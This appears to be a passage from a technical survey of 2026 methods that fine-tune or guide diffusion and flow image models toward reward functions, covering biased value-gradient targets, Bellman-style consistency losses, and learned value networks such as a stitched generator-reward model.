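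The target deliberately omits part of the value gradient. Changing a partly generated image affects both the expected reward and the future control cost, but the target includes only the effect on the reward. Bergmeister and colleagues considered estimators that include the control cost, but found them too noisy or too computationally demanding for images. The simplified target is exact at the start of training and in the special case of a Gaussian base model with a linear reward, but is generally biased otherwise.

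It still achieved the highest reward among the methods compared on all three tasks: object composition, text in images and human preference. It reached the peak reward of Flow-GRPO, a policy gradient method, in up to 50 times fewer updates. This supports the same conclusion as the VGG-Flow tests, since the reward rises quickly here even though the value gradient is known to be incomplete.

### Other consistency losses and value networks

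Several other image-generation methods from 2026 use Bellman-style consistency. *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards* (2026) steers a flow model towards several rewards at once and describes fitting a value function by minimising a squared Bellman residual. In practice, it repeatedly fits the network to targets computed from the network's previous estimate, so it bootstraps rather than minimising the full residual. The network estimates the value of the guided flow, which need not be the optimal value.

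*Temporal Difference Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) makes a model's predictions consistent across denoising steps to produce better images in few sampling steps. It improved image quality over its baseline at almost every number of steps tested, but it involves no reward model, so this result is not evidence about value functions for alignment. *Generalized Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control and FBSDEs* (2026) starts from an HJB equation for fine-tuning with noise, the setting in which the value function is usually smooth.

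Other methods learn values at noisy states from rewards. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) builds a value network from the pretrained generator, trains it with PPO and uses it to steer sampling. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) joins the early layers of an image generator to the later layers of a reward model. It adds noise to an existing image and trains the joined network to predict the clean image's reward from the noisy version. Minimising the squared error makes the network predict the average reward of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, which avoids the blur of a one-step prediction.

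This training takes only about 10 GPU-hours for one pairing of a reward model with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Using the network's gradient made one guidance method 3.7 times as fast and halved its peak memory use. The values describe what the base model would produce on average, not the best result that steering could achieve. Wrong values on the training images raise the loss directly, and anyone can check the values by fully denoising a sample of noisy images and scoring the results.
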